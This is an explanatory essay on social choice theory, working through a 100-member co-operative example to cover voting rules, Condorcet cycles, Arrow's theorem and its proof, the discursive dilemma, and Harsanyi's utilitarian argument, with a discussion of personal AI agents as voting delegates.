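# Combining many people's preferences into shared decisions, and finding out what those people want

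## What does it mean to combine people's preferences in a networked system?

Groups often have to make one decision even though their members want different things. A town has one budget, and friends eating out together must pick one restaurant. Social choice theory studies procedures for turning these differing wishes into a single decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, two 18th-century French scholars who defended rival voting systems. Its present form comes from the American economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy five conditions that each look reasonable.

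A *networked governance system*, which is a working term and not a standard one, is a decision system in which connected people can take part in several ways, often continuously. Unlike voters in an ordinary election, who vote on a fixed day, they can vote in any week of the year, lend their vote to a stranger and take it back a month later, or leave the voting to a program that has learned something about their views. Like every form of governance, as the security technologist Schneier describes it in *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, such a system turns individual beliefs and preferences into group decisions, then uses feedback on how those decisions are working to correct them.

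### Preferences, rankings and utility

Suppose a co-operative with 100 members has to choose one of three projects, A, B or C. A member who would rather have A than B has a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are evaluations rather than beliefs about facts, such as the belief that A would cost less. They are subjective because they belong to somebody, so a member can prefer A to B even if A isn't better in any impersonal sense. They are also comparative, so a member who dislikes all three projects can still prefer A to B.

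Many members will have mixed feelings. Project A might be the cheapest and project B the best looking. To fill in a ballot, a member has to combine these considerations into one overall preference. Steedman and Krause showed in 1986 that no rule for doing this can meet four plausible conditions and also guarantee a complete and consistent overall ordering, so a single member can run into the same kind of trouble as a group.

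A *ranking* lists the options from the one a person wants most to the one they want least. Such a list exists only if the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the person finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, they also find A at least as good as C.

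Real people do not always meet these requirements. A member who has never read the proposal for C may have no view on it yet, but may form one after reading it. More information does not fill every gap. Somebody may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, yet such a person will still fill in all three blank lines on a ballot. Preferences can also fail to be transitive. In a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first has no sugar and each of the others has one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between them, but someone who takes coffee black clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

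The best-known argument that rational preferences must be transitive is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to exchange a stamp for a preferred one. Starting with A, the collector pays to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends with the original stamp and 30 cents less. The argument works only if the collector remains willing to pay for each exchange regardless of earlier ones, which a critic can reject. Social choice theory nonetheless usually starts from complete and transitive rankings, and the members of the co-operative have them.

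A ranking leaves out how much a person cares. *Utility* is a number that represents how much a person wants an option. In its weakest, ordinal form, only the order of the numbers counts, so utility carries no more information than the ranking. A member who puts A before B before C could have the utilities 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, refining an idea of Frank Ramsey's, used lotteries to measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another. We assign the value 1 to the member's favourite, A, and 0 to the least favourite, C. We then offer a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise, and vary *p* until the member has no preference between the two. If that happens at *p* = 0.8, the utility of B is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and B is nearly as good as A for this member. A neighbour with the same ranking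 might reach that point at *p* = 0.1, which would make B hardly better than C for the neighbour.

Differences on such a scale are meaningful, as differences in degrees Celsius are, but its zero and unit are arbitrary, and each member has a separate scale. Whether one member's 0.8 can be compared with another's is disputed. Arrow held that comparisons of utility between people are meaningless, while the economist Amartya Sen argued that a planner ranking states of society may need them.

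### Profiles and aggregation rules

A *profile* is the full list of everyone's preferences over the options. The co-operative's profile has 100 entries, and they fall into three groups:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 25 | B | C | A |
| 35 | C | B | A |

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns a profile into one collective choice or ranking. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* distinguishes a social choice function, which picks a single winner, from a social welfare function, which ranks all the options. A co-operative with money for one project needs only a winner, unless some money might be left over for a runner-up, in which case it needs a ranking.

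In standard notation, *R*ᵢ is the ranking of member *i*, the profile is the list ⟨*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ⟩, and the rule is a function *F* that assigns a result to every profile in its domain. The rule must therefore give a result for profiles that never occur as well as the one that does. Even tiny groups have many possible rules. If two people each vote for one of two options, there are four possible profiles. Each profile can result in a win for either option or a tie, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible rules. These include majority rule, a rule that makes one of the two people a dictator, and a rule that picks the option the majority rejects.

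Theorists narrow the choice of rules by setting conditions that a rule should meet. One condition, anonymity, requires that the result stay the same when members exchange ballots. The table above already builds in anonymity, since it shows how many members hold each ranking but not who they are. Rules that weight some people's votes more than others' violate this condition. Several rules can satisfy a reasonable list of conditions and still pick different winners from the same profile, which is why the Stanford chapter treats the choice of a rule as a value judgment.

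### What people say and what they do

Nobody can observe members' preferences directly, so the entries in a profile must come from what members say or do. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, in a vote, survey, interview or written instruction. A *revealed preference* is what a person's choices imply they want, given assumptions about how they choose. *Elicitation* is any procedure for finding out people's preferences, by asking or by watching. Asking and watching can give conflicting evidence, as when a member puts B first on a survey but spends every free weekend fundraising for A.

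In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. Under that definition, a choice could never misrepresent a preference. Economists have largely declined to go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences. An example in the Stanford chapter shows what this definition leaves out. A smart pantry records that its owner takes Doritos whenever they are available, and its software infers that the owner prefers them. But the owner might prefer healthier food and give in to habit when the bag is within reach. Describing that case requires an idea of preference that is separate from behaviour.

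### Three channels into the count

The simplest way to take part is to vote in person. In 2026, residents of Albuquerque's District 6, some as young as 11, could vote on how to spend $1.7 million of the city's budget (Frederick, *Albuquerque District 6 voters can weigh in on how to spend $1.7M*, 2026). More than 7,000 cities use this process, called participatory budgeting, according to *Participatory budgeting moves beyond the pilot stage in Albuquerque* (Frederick, 2026).

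*Delegation* means handing one's vote to another person or to a software agent. Delegation to a person is common in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online bodies whose members typically hold voting power through digital tokens. In the DAO behind ENS, a naming service on the Ethereum blockchain, token holders can vote on major matters themselves or delegate their voting power, and can switch delegates at any time. Delegation is called liquid democracy when delegates can pass the votes they receive on to someone else. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) discusses liquid democracy as an option for DAOs.

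A *personal agent* is a program that holds a model of one person's preferences and acts or votes for that person. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where such an agent interviews its user and then, while the user is away, writes opinions and ranks proposed group statements on the user's behalf. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and had hosted 140 deliberations. The deliberations have no fixed end, and the site recalculates the winning statement when a user edits an opinion or a ranking.

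The channels differ in whose judgment is counted. A human delegate has opinions of their own and casts the same vote for everyone who chose them, so the aggregation rule receives one ranking with extra weight instead of several separate ones. A personal agent is not supposed to add opinions of its own, and Low and colleagues stipulate that their agents have none. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) makes a similar distinction between selecting an existing proxy, which most research on proxy voting has studied, and personalising an AI representative. For subjective decisions, there is no correct answer to check the personalised representative against. If the agent's model of its user is wrong, the profile contains a ranking that nobody holds.

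### Formation, elicitation and aggregation

Collective decision-making divides into three problems: how people form preferences, how a system elicits them, and how a rule combines them.

People form preferences before they vote. The co-operative's members formed their rankings by reading proposals, listening to neighbours and perhaps noticing who was behind each project, and they could rank only the options somebody had given them. The institution that counts their preferences has usually helped shape them. Some theorists go further and hold that people construct an overall preference when somebody asks for it. If they are right, a questionnaire helps form the preference it is meant to measure, and there is no earlier overall preference that it could measure incorrectly.

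Elicitation can lose information even when people know what they want. A ballot with space for one project would record that 25 members like B best, but not that they like A least. People may also misreport their preferences on purpose if they expect a false answer to bring a better result. With personal agents, members may misreport even to their own software. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* models how much of their preferences users strategically reveal to the AI that represents them.

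Aggregation has the most exact theory of the three, and most of that theory starts from a complete profile, after preferences have been formed and elicited. Its theorems hold wherever the rankings came from, but their practical value depends partly on whether those rankings are accurate. If a badly worded survey had moved ten members of the co-operative from one group to another, even an ideal rule would combine the wrong rankings.

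The problems also interact in ways that can help, because a change in how people form preferences can remove what looks like a defect of the voting rule. In deliberative polls, organisers record participants' preferences before and after group discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice reports that the results fit the hypothesis that discussion leads people to see the options along one shared dimension, such as a scale from low to high taxes, although the evidence is still thin. If everyone has a favourite point on such a scale and likes options less the further they are from it on either side, majorities cannot prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

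### Wishes, considered wishes and interests

Even a perfect record of everyone's preferences would leave open which preferences ought to count. "What people want" may mean their *current wishes*, the ranking they would give today with their present information and mood. It may mean their *wishes after reflection*, the ranking they would give after studying the proposals and hearing the objections. Or it may mean their *interests*, what would make their lives go better, whether or not they would ever ask for it. These can differ even when everyone agrees. For example, two men may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, so their shared wish rests on estimates that cannot both be right. Few philosophers think that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off, though several defend refined versions of the idea. But anyone who votes for another person's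 interests against that person's declared wishes has to claim to know better, and the case for doing so is weakest where people disagree about what a good life is.

Designers of personal agents face the same choice. Schneier imagines an AI that votes thousands of times a day, based either on the preferences it infers its owner has or on those the owner would have after reading up on the issues. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) contrasts delegates, who in this older sense of the word follow people's expressed preferences, with trustees, who act in people's best interests even when these conflict with their preferences. Researchers typically test language models as delegates, by comparing the models' answers with what people said in surveys. A high score is evidence that a model can predict what people currently want, but not what they would want if they were better informed or what would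 be best for them.

The same limits apply to other measurements. Votes, surveys and written instructions measure current wishes, provided that people understand the question and answer honestly. Observed choices also reflect current wishes, but mixed with the effects of habit, fatigue and the options available. The same is true of the comparisons developers use to train language models, where a person picks the better of two answers on the spot. A poll after a discussion comes closest to measuring wishes after reflection, though a different discussion with different briefing papers might have produced different results. A personal agent can at best reproduce its user's wishes as they were when its data was collected, and so can a *digital twin*, a language model given data about one person and asked to answer as that person would. If the designers instruct either of them to answer as a better-informed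 version of the person, the output is a prediction that only the person, once informed, could confirm.

None of these instruments measures people's interests. To learn what those are, an investigator would need evidence of how people's lives went after the decision and an account of what makes a life go well. The members of a co-operative may disagree about what makes a life go well as much as they do about A, B and C.

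## Why can no rule for combining rankings meet every reasonable demand?

In the co-operative's vote, 40 members rank project A first, then B, then C; 25 rank them B, C, A; and 35 rank them C, B, A. Four well-known rules pick three different winners from these ballots, so members who agree on the count can still disagree about which project won.

### Four rules and three winners

*Plurality* counts only first choices. An *instant run-off* removes the option with the fewest first choices, transfers each of its ballots to the next option listed, and repeats this until one option has a majority. *Pairwise majority*, or Condorcet's method, holds a separate contest between each pair of options. An option that beats all the others is the *Condorcet winner*. The *Borda count* gives points by position. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place earns one, and a third place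 earns none.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 40 | 25 | 35 | A |
| Run-off, final round | 40 | eliminated | 60 | C |
| Pairwise majority | loses to B and to C, 40–60 each time | beats A 60–40 and C 65–35 | beats A 60–40, loses to B 35–65 | B |
| Borda count | 80 | 125 | 95 | B |

Plurality elects A even though 60 members put it last. C wins the run-off because B drops out and all 25 of its ballots go to C. B wins the pairwise contests and the Borda count because the 75 members who don't rank it first all rank it second. The ballots are the same in every row of the table, so the outcome depends on the rule as well as the rankings.

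The same split has happened in real elections. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) reanalyzes the ballots from the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which used instant run-off. The Progressive Bob Kiss won, but the Republican Kurt Wright would have won under plurality, and the Democrat Andy Montroll would have beaten any rival head to head. In Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022, Nick Begich was also the Condorcet winner, but he was eliminated first because he had the fewest first choices.

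*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) points out that, with three candidates, a run-off misses the Condorcet winner exactly when that candidate has the fewest first choices. A Condorcet winner who reaches the final must win it, because the final is a pairwise contest. According to *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), many social choice theorists count such misses against the run-off. Its defenders can reply that Condorcet methods often elect the candidate with the fewest first choices, which a run-off never does. B is the first choice of only a quarter of the co-operative, which might matter if the project needs enthusiastic volunteers.

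### Majorities that go round in a circle

Pairwise majority voting, which seems the natural way to combine rankings, sometimes gives no answer. Suppose three voters have the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each voter is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative. Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

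The co-operative is itself close to a cycle. If 11 of the 35 members who rank C first swapped their second and third choices, A would beat B by 51 to 49, B would still beat C by 65 to 35, and C would still beat A by 60 to 40. A chair who held votes on two options at a time could then produce any result by choosing which pair went first. Starting with A against B leads to C, starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with A against C leads to B.

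How often should we expect this? The standard theoretical answer assumes that every voter picks one of the six possible rankings at random. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, gives a short derivation of a result he traces to Georges-Théodule Guilbaud in 1952. Write each ranking as three answers, +1 for yes and −1 for no, to the questions "A over B?", "B over C?" and "C over A?". A consistent voter never gives three equal answers, so a cycle occurs when the three majority answers *a*, *b* and *c* are equal. The expression ¼(1 + *ab* + *bc* + *ca*) is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, and its average is therefore the probability of a cycle. For one random voter, the product of any two answers averages −1/3. In a large electorate two majority answers behave like the signs of two normally distributed variables with that correlation, which gives

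1 − 3 arccos(−1/3) / 2π ≈ 0.088.

With three options, about 9% of profiles are cyclic, but with only three voters the share is 5.6% (12 of 216). Cycles are more likely with more options. In simulations with 25 random voters and ten options, nearly half the profiles have no Condorcet winner.

Real voters do not choose their rankings at random. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings. They found no cycle in the 212 parliamentary elections and one in the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. Todd and Volić used actual ranked ballots, as well as polls from a free public website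 for group decisions. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) also treated sports results and rankings of cities as elections.

| Data | Number | Share without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| National election surveys (Barbaro and Kurella) | 253 | 0.4%, or none after weighting |
| US ranked-choice elections (Todd and Volić) | 538 | 0.4% |
| Scottish council elections (Todd and Volić) | 1,070 | 1.3% |
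| Australian elections (Todd and Volić) | 328 | 0% |
| Online group polls (Todd and Volić) | 22,309 | 26% |

In the wider collection, 14% of the "elections" had no outright Condorcet winner, and 63% of the city rankings had none. Some of these cases, like some of the online polls, are ties rather than cycles.

Cycles are rare in national politics because voters' rankings have a common structure. Barbaro and Kurella found that people rate parties lower the further the parties seem from their own position on a left–right scale, so a party in the middle seldom comes last. Even close races rarely produce a cycle. In the Dutch election of 2017, D66 beat the VVD by 15 respondents in the sample, and the VVD beat GroenLinks by eight. Reversing both results would make a cycle, but only 50 of 938 respondents held the one ranking that supports both reversals, which puts GroenLinks first, the VVD second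 and D66 third.

The online polls are much closer to what a networked governance system would run. Those with a Condorcet winner had on average 33 ballots and nine options. Andrew Myers, who runs the website, found cycles in 17% of polls with at least ten votes but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100. The organizers of a city-wide vote can probably ignore cycles, but a working group of 15 people choosing among nine proposals should have a rule for handling them.

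### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that handles every profile, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when somebody changes their vote. These problems arise only with three or more options, and Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid them. His question covered more than ballots, since *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* begins with two ways a capitalist democracy makes social choices, voting and the market.

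His theorem concerns rules that produce a full collective ranking. In the table below, *xRᵢy* means that member *i* finds *x* at least as good as *y*, and *xPᵢy* means that *i* strictly prefers *x*. Without subscripts, *R* and *P* describe the collective ranking, where *R* = *F*(*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ).

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives a result whatever the members' rankings are | *F* is defined for every list ⟨*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ⟩ of complete, transitive rankings |
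| Ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | *R* is complete and transitive |
| Weak Pareto principle | If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, so does the group | If *xPᵢy* for all *i*, then *xPy* |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of *x* and *y* depends only on how members order *x* and *y* | If every *i* orders *x* and *y* the same way in two profiles, then *xRy* in the first exactly when *xR\*y* in the second |
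| Non-dictatorship | No single member always gets their way | There is no *i* such that *xPᵢy* implies *xPy* for every profile and every *x* and *y* |

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of members greater than one.

Pairwise majority meets every condition except ordering. Plurality fails independence, as the co-operative's ballots show. If the 35 members who rank C first moved B to the top, B would go from trailing A by 25 to 40 to leading it by 60 to 40, although nobody had changed their mind about A and B. A dictator in Arrow's sense need not have power over anyone. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes a committee of three that includes a conformist called Zelig, who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. Zelig is then always in the majority, so he counts as a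 dictator. Universal domain excludes such cases, because it requires the rule to handle profiles in which one member disagrees with all the others.

### The proof, step by step

Arrow's theorem has several proofs. The lecture slides *Elegant proof of Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem* outline a three-step version by Amartya Sen. It assumes a rule that meets the first four conditions and shows that it must have a dictator.

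A group of members is *decisive* for *x* over *y* if the collective ranking puts *x* above *y* whenever everyone in the group does, whatever the other members think. It is *weakly decisive* if the collective ranking puts *x* above *y* whenever everyone in the group does and everyone outside it puts *y* above *x*.

A group that is weakly decisive for one pair of options is fully decisive for every pair. Suppose a group G is weakly decisive for A over B, and take any profile in which all of G prefer A to C. Now move only B on each ballot, so that G's members rank it between A and C and everyone else ranks it first. The collective ranking must put A above B, because G is weakly decisive on that pair, and B above C, because everyone now prefers B to C. By transitivity, it puts A above C. Moving B did not change anyone's order of A and C, so by independence the collective ranking must also put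 A above C in the original profile. G is therefore fully decisive for A over C. A similar argument, in which G ranks C, A, B and everyone else puts A last, shows that G is fully decisive for C over B. Repeating these two arguments covers every pair of options in both directions.

A decisive group can also shrink. Split a decisive group of two or more into two parts, G₁ and G₂, and consider this profile:

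| Members | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G₁ | A, B, C |
| G₂ | B, C, A |
| Everyone else | C, A, B |

These are Condorcet's three rankings again. Both parts of the group prefer B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, then G₁ has prevailed against everyone else on that pair and is weakly decisive. If A is not above C, then B must be above A, because B is above C. Only G₂ prefers B to A, so G₂ is weakly decisive. Either way, a smaller group has power over one pair, and the argument in the previous paragraph extends that power to all pairs.

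The whole membership is decisive by the weak Pareto principle. If we split it in two, keep the decisive part, and repeat, we reach a single decisive member, who is a dictator. For the co-operative's 100 members, seven splits into near-equal halves are enough.

### What each way out costs

Arrow called his conditions value judgments and accepted that a group might sometimes do well to drop one. Two of them are hard to drop. Without non-dictatorship, one member can rule, and without the weak Pareto principle, the rule could impose a fixed ranking regardless of the ballots or invert one member's wishes. Sen showed that the Pareto principle can conflict with even a minimal right of individuals to decide their own private affairs, but his argument does not supply a voting rule. The serious proposals relax the other three conditions or add information that rankings leave out.

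*Restricting the preferences.* The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majorities cannot cycle when everyone has a favourite point on one shared scale and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Theorists call such preferences *single-peaked*. The co-operative's ballots fit this pattern with the options in the order A, B, C, perhaps from cheapest to dearest, since nobody puts B last. If the members are numbered in order of their favourites, 1 to 40 want A, 41 to 65 want B, and 66 to 100 want C. The two in the middle, numbers 50 and 51, both want B, so B is the median favourite. The median favourite wins its pairwise contests because, against any option to its left, it has the votes of the median member and everyone to the right, and the reverse holds for any option to its right. With an even number of members, the two in the middle may have different favourites,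 which can produce a tie.

But the rule works only for groups whose preferences happen to have this shape, which no constitution can require. As shown above, eleven members were enough to break the pattern. Large electorates do not fit it strictly either. Barbaro and Kurella observe that nearly every possible ranking appears in large samples, and that cycles are absent because preferences are *roughly* single-peaked. When people judge options on two or more dimensions, such as cost and location, the conditions that guarantee a Condorcet winner become so strict that real groups are very unlikely to meet them.

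*Giving up independence.* Almost every familiar voting rule violates independence. Barbaro and Kurella show how the Borda count does so. Suppose 60 of 100 voters rank A, B, C and the other 40 rank B, C, A. B wins with 140 points to A's 120, although a majority prefers A to B. If C, which is nobody's favourite, is taken off the ballot, A wins by 60 to 40. Borda's defenders answer that the minority ranks A two places below B, which may be a sign that it feels more strongly. Stanford's textbook chapter gives a weaker independence condition that the Borda count does meet, which lets the rule consider how many options a voter places between two others. (The chapter also finds that one method of training language models on pooled comparisons approximates the Borda count.) But the gap between two options on a ballot depends on which others are nominated, so it is a crude measure of strength of feeling,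 and both voters and nominators can manipulate it.

Markus Schulze's method lets a third option affect how two others are ranked only when majorities conflict. It follows chains of pairwise victories and rates each chain by its narrowest margin. One option ranks above another if its strongest chain to that option is stronger than the strongest chain back. In the co-operative, after the 11 members have swapped their lower choices, A beats B by 2 votes, B beats C by 30, and C beats A by 20. B's chain to A, through C, has strength 20, and A's direct victory over B has strength 2, so B ranks above A. The full ranking is B, C, A. In effect, the method overrules the narrowest majority. Todd and Volić's data include two American elections with cycles, one of them the 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. There Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo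 by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The Schulze method would have overruled the majority of 46 and elected Hutchinson, who also won the actual run-off.

The 51 members who prefer A to B may still feel cheated, because A would have won if nobody had proposed C. There is also no one obvious way to break a cycle. Todd and Volić propose BallotRank, a rule that adapts Google's method for ranking web pages. They report that it often chose a different winner from the Schulze method in the 16 American and Scottish elections without a Condorcet winner.

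The co-operative needs only a winner, so perhaps a full ranking is too much to require. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied to groups a standard of rationality meant only for individuals. Arrow replied that transitivity keeps the outcome independent of the path taken to it. Without that independence, the co-operative's chair could steer the decision to any of three results. A milder relaxation keeps strict preferences transitive but not ties, so A can tie with B and B with C while A beats C. Allan Gibbard proved that under Arrow's other conditions this leads to oligarchy, in which some set of members gets its way whenever they all agree, and each of them can block a strict preference that goes against their own. If the oligarchy includes everybody, the rule is democratic enough but indecisive. The co-operative's members disagree about every pair of projects,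 so the rule would declare all three tied.

*Using more than rankings.* Sen instead concluded from the theorem that rankings carry too little information for good social choices. If members can report how strongly they want each project, a rule can weigh an intense minority against a lukewarm majority. But Sen showed that the impossibility remains when each member's utility is measured on a separate scale. To avoid it, the rule must also make the comparisons between people that Arrow rejected.

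### Linked questions

Groups often answer several yes-or-no questions whose answers must fit together. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. By law, the defendant owes damages if and only if a valid contract existed and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
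| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority holds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. For questions linked in this way, no procedure can accept every consistent set of individual judgments, treat all members equally, decide each question by the same method using only the votes on that question, and always reach a complete and consistent set of answers.

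Deciding each question only from the votes on it plays much the same role here as independence does in Arrow's theorem. Condorcet's cycle is an example of the same problem. If his three voters are asked "A over B?", "B over C?" and "C over A?", a majority says yes to each question, although no one could consistently say yes to all three.

The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two premises and deriving the verdict from them, in which case the defendant is liable, or by voting only on the verdict, in which case the defendant is not liable. A co-operative can run into the same contradiction if it votes separately on whether a repair is necessary, whether it is affordable and whether to do it, so it would be wise to decide beforehand which votes will count.

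When a group votes on proposals separately, the combined result can be one that nobody voted for, even when no answer contradicts another. Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker constructed an example with 13 voters and three proposals. One voter supports all three proposals, three voters each support a different pair, and the other nine support one each, with three voters for each proposal. Every proposal fails by 7 votes to 6, so the group rejects all three, although no voter did.

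### Does the theorem make democracy meaningless?

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that the lack of a perfect rule undermines the idea of democracy as government by the will of the people. He reasoned that if different fair rules pick different winners from the same ballots, no winner can claim to be what the people want. And if majorities cycle, the result may depend on who arranges the order of voting. Riker still valued elections as a way to remove bad rulers, but he denied that they could express a popular will.

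The evidence on cycles considerably weakens the second half of that argument. Arrow later remarked that he had proved only that every system can work badly at times. In the national elections that Barbaro and Kurella studied, one option almost always beats every other head to head, and 93.4% of Borda winners are also Condorcet winners, so two rules based on very different reasoning usually agree. A defender of Riker could still reply that these surveys covered a short list of established parties and candidates, while Riker's own examples included votes in legislatures. One was the US House of Representatives' 1846 votes on the Wilmot Proviso, a proposal to ban slavery in territory taken from Mexico. Lawmakers, unlike voters in a general election, can add amendments and reorder votes.

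The disagreement between rules is harder to dismiss, since the rules in use often fail to choose the Condorcet winner. In parliamentary elections under proportional representation, the party that would have beaten every other head to head became the largest party only 61% of the time, though it usually joined the government. In Mexico's 2000 presidential election, Vicente Fox won the most votes but lost every pairwise comparison in the survey data. But these results are better evidence against particular rules than against the idea that people collectively prefer some outcomes to others. When B beats every rival and also wins the Borda count, as in the co-operative, it is meaningful to say that the members prefer B, even if a plurality vote would have chosen A.

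Riker's claim is strongest when there is a cycle, because the winner then depends partly on the rule or the agenda. But Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that cycles can be good for a democracy. If no majority is stable, today's losers have a reason to keep taking part, because they may find new allies and win the next vote.

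## Can a rule count how strongly people care, and will they tell the truth?

B wins the co-operative's pairwise contests and its Borda count, but neither method accounts for how much the members care. Suppose every member has a utility of 1 for their first choice, 0.1 for their second and 0 for their last. The totals are then 40 for A, 37.5 for C and 32.5 for B, the reverse of the Borda order. If the second choice is worth 0.9 instead, B is far ahead.

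| Utility of the middle choice | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 32.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 62.5 | 47.5 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 92.5 | 57.5 |

The ballots are the same in every row, so a rule that uses only rankings gives the same result whether the co-operative would be happy with B or would barely put up with it. Using the Borda count amounts to assuming the utilities in the third row, since Borda points are exactly twice that row's totals. Asking members for their utilities and adding them up would solve this, but only if the numbers mean the same thing for everyone and members report them honestly.

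### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The totals above assume that the step from last choice to first is equally large for every member. Choices between gambles can't show whether this is true, because they measure each person's utilities on a separate scale. Doubling the utilities of the 25 members who rank B first would not change any of their choices, even between gambles, but in the 0.1 case it would raise B's total to 57.5, while A and C have 40 each.

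Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, separates two kinds of comparison. Deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert means comparing *differences* in utility, or how much each friend would gain. Deciding which friend is worse off to begin with means comparing *levels*. Adding utilities requires a common unit for differences, but not a common zero point.

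Sen's way out of Arrow's theorem requires some comparison between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three kinds, any one of which is enough. The last column below shows how each applies to the co-operative when middle choices are worth 0.1.

| What the rule can compare between people | A rule this makes possible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | *Maximin*: choose the option whose worst-off member does best | B, since nobody ranks it last |
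| Differences | Choose the highest total utility | A |
| Whether each person is above or below a meaningful zero | Choose the option that leaves the fewest people below zero | B, if members count their last choice as worse than building nothing |

Better information therefore makes good rules possible, but a group still has to choose among them. Even if it can compare people's utilities, it must decide whether high total utility matters more than the welfare of the worst-off.

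Economists have long disputed whether anyone can make such comparisons. Lionel Robbins argued influentially in 1932 that they aren't meaningful, and many economists still hold that we know too little about other people's minds to make them. Harsanyi replied that people's utilities differ for reasons, such as their genes, education and experience, so if we knew the psychological laws involved, we could work out what another person would get from a given situation. We know these laws poorly, so our comparisons will often be wrong, but they can only be wrong if they mean something. He conceded that some cases may be hopeless, such as deciding whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art really enjoy it as much as they claim.

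Others have looked for a common unit. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends one from the 19th-century economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. A drawback is that, by this measure, someone with finer perception gains more from the same rise in income. Running everyone's scale from 0 to 1, as in the co-operative example, has a different drawback: it treats a modest person content with cheap food as no better off than someone who is satisfied only by caviar and has finally been served it.

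### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Even with a common unit, why add utilities rather than, say, multiply them? Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave an answer that starts from decisions under risk. It has three premises:

- Each person's evaluation of risky prospects follows expected utility theory. Among other things, this means that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others does not change which of them is better.
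- The group's evaluation follows the same theory.
- If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and it is better for the group if it is also better for someone.

From these premises it follows that the group must rank prospects by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) show why in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, using an example with two people and some fruit. Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. The example sets the utility of a coconut at 0 for each of them, and the group's utility at 0 when both get coconuts. It then compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his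 strawberry.

Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of getting the fruit they like better in either toss. Each toss is therefore as good as the other for Ann, and likewise for Bob, so by the third premise the two are equally good for the group. If *x* is the group's utility when both get what they like, the first toss is worth ½*x*. The second is worth half the group's utility when only Ann gets what she likes, plus half its utility when only Bob gets what he likes. So *x* is the sum of those two utilities. When Bob's fruit is fixed, the group's evaluation must follow Ann's, so her part of the sum is her own utility *a* times some constant weight *w*. Bob's part is likewise his utility *s* times a constant weight *v*, which gives *x* = *wa* + *vs*.

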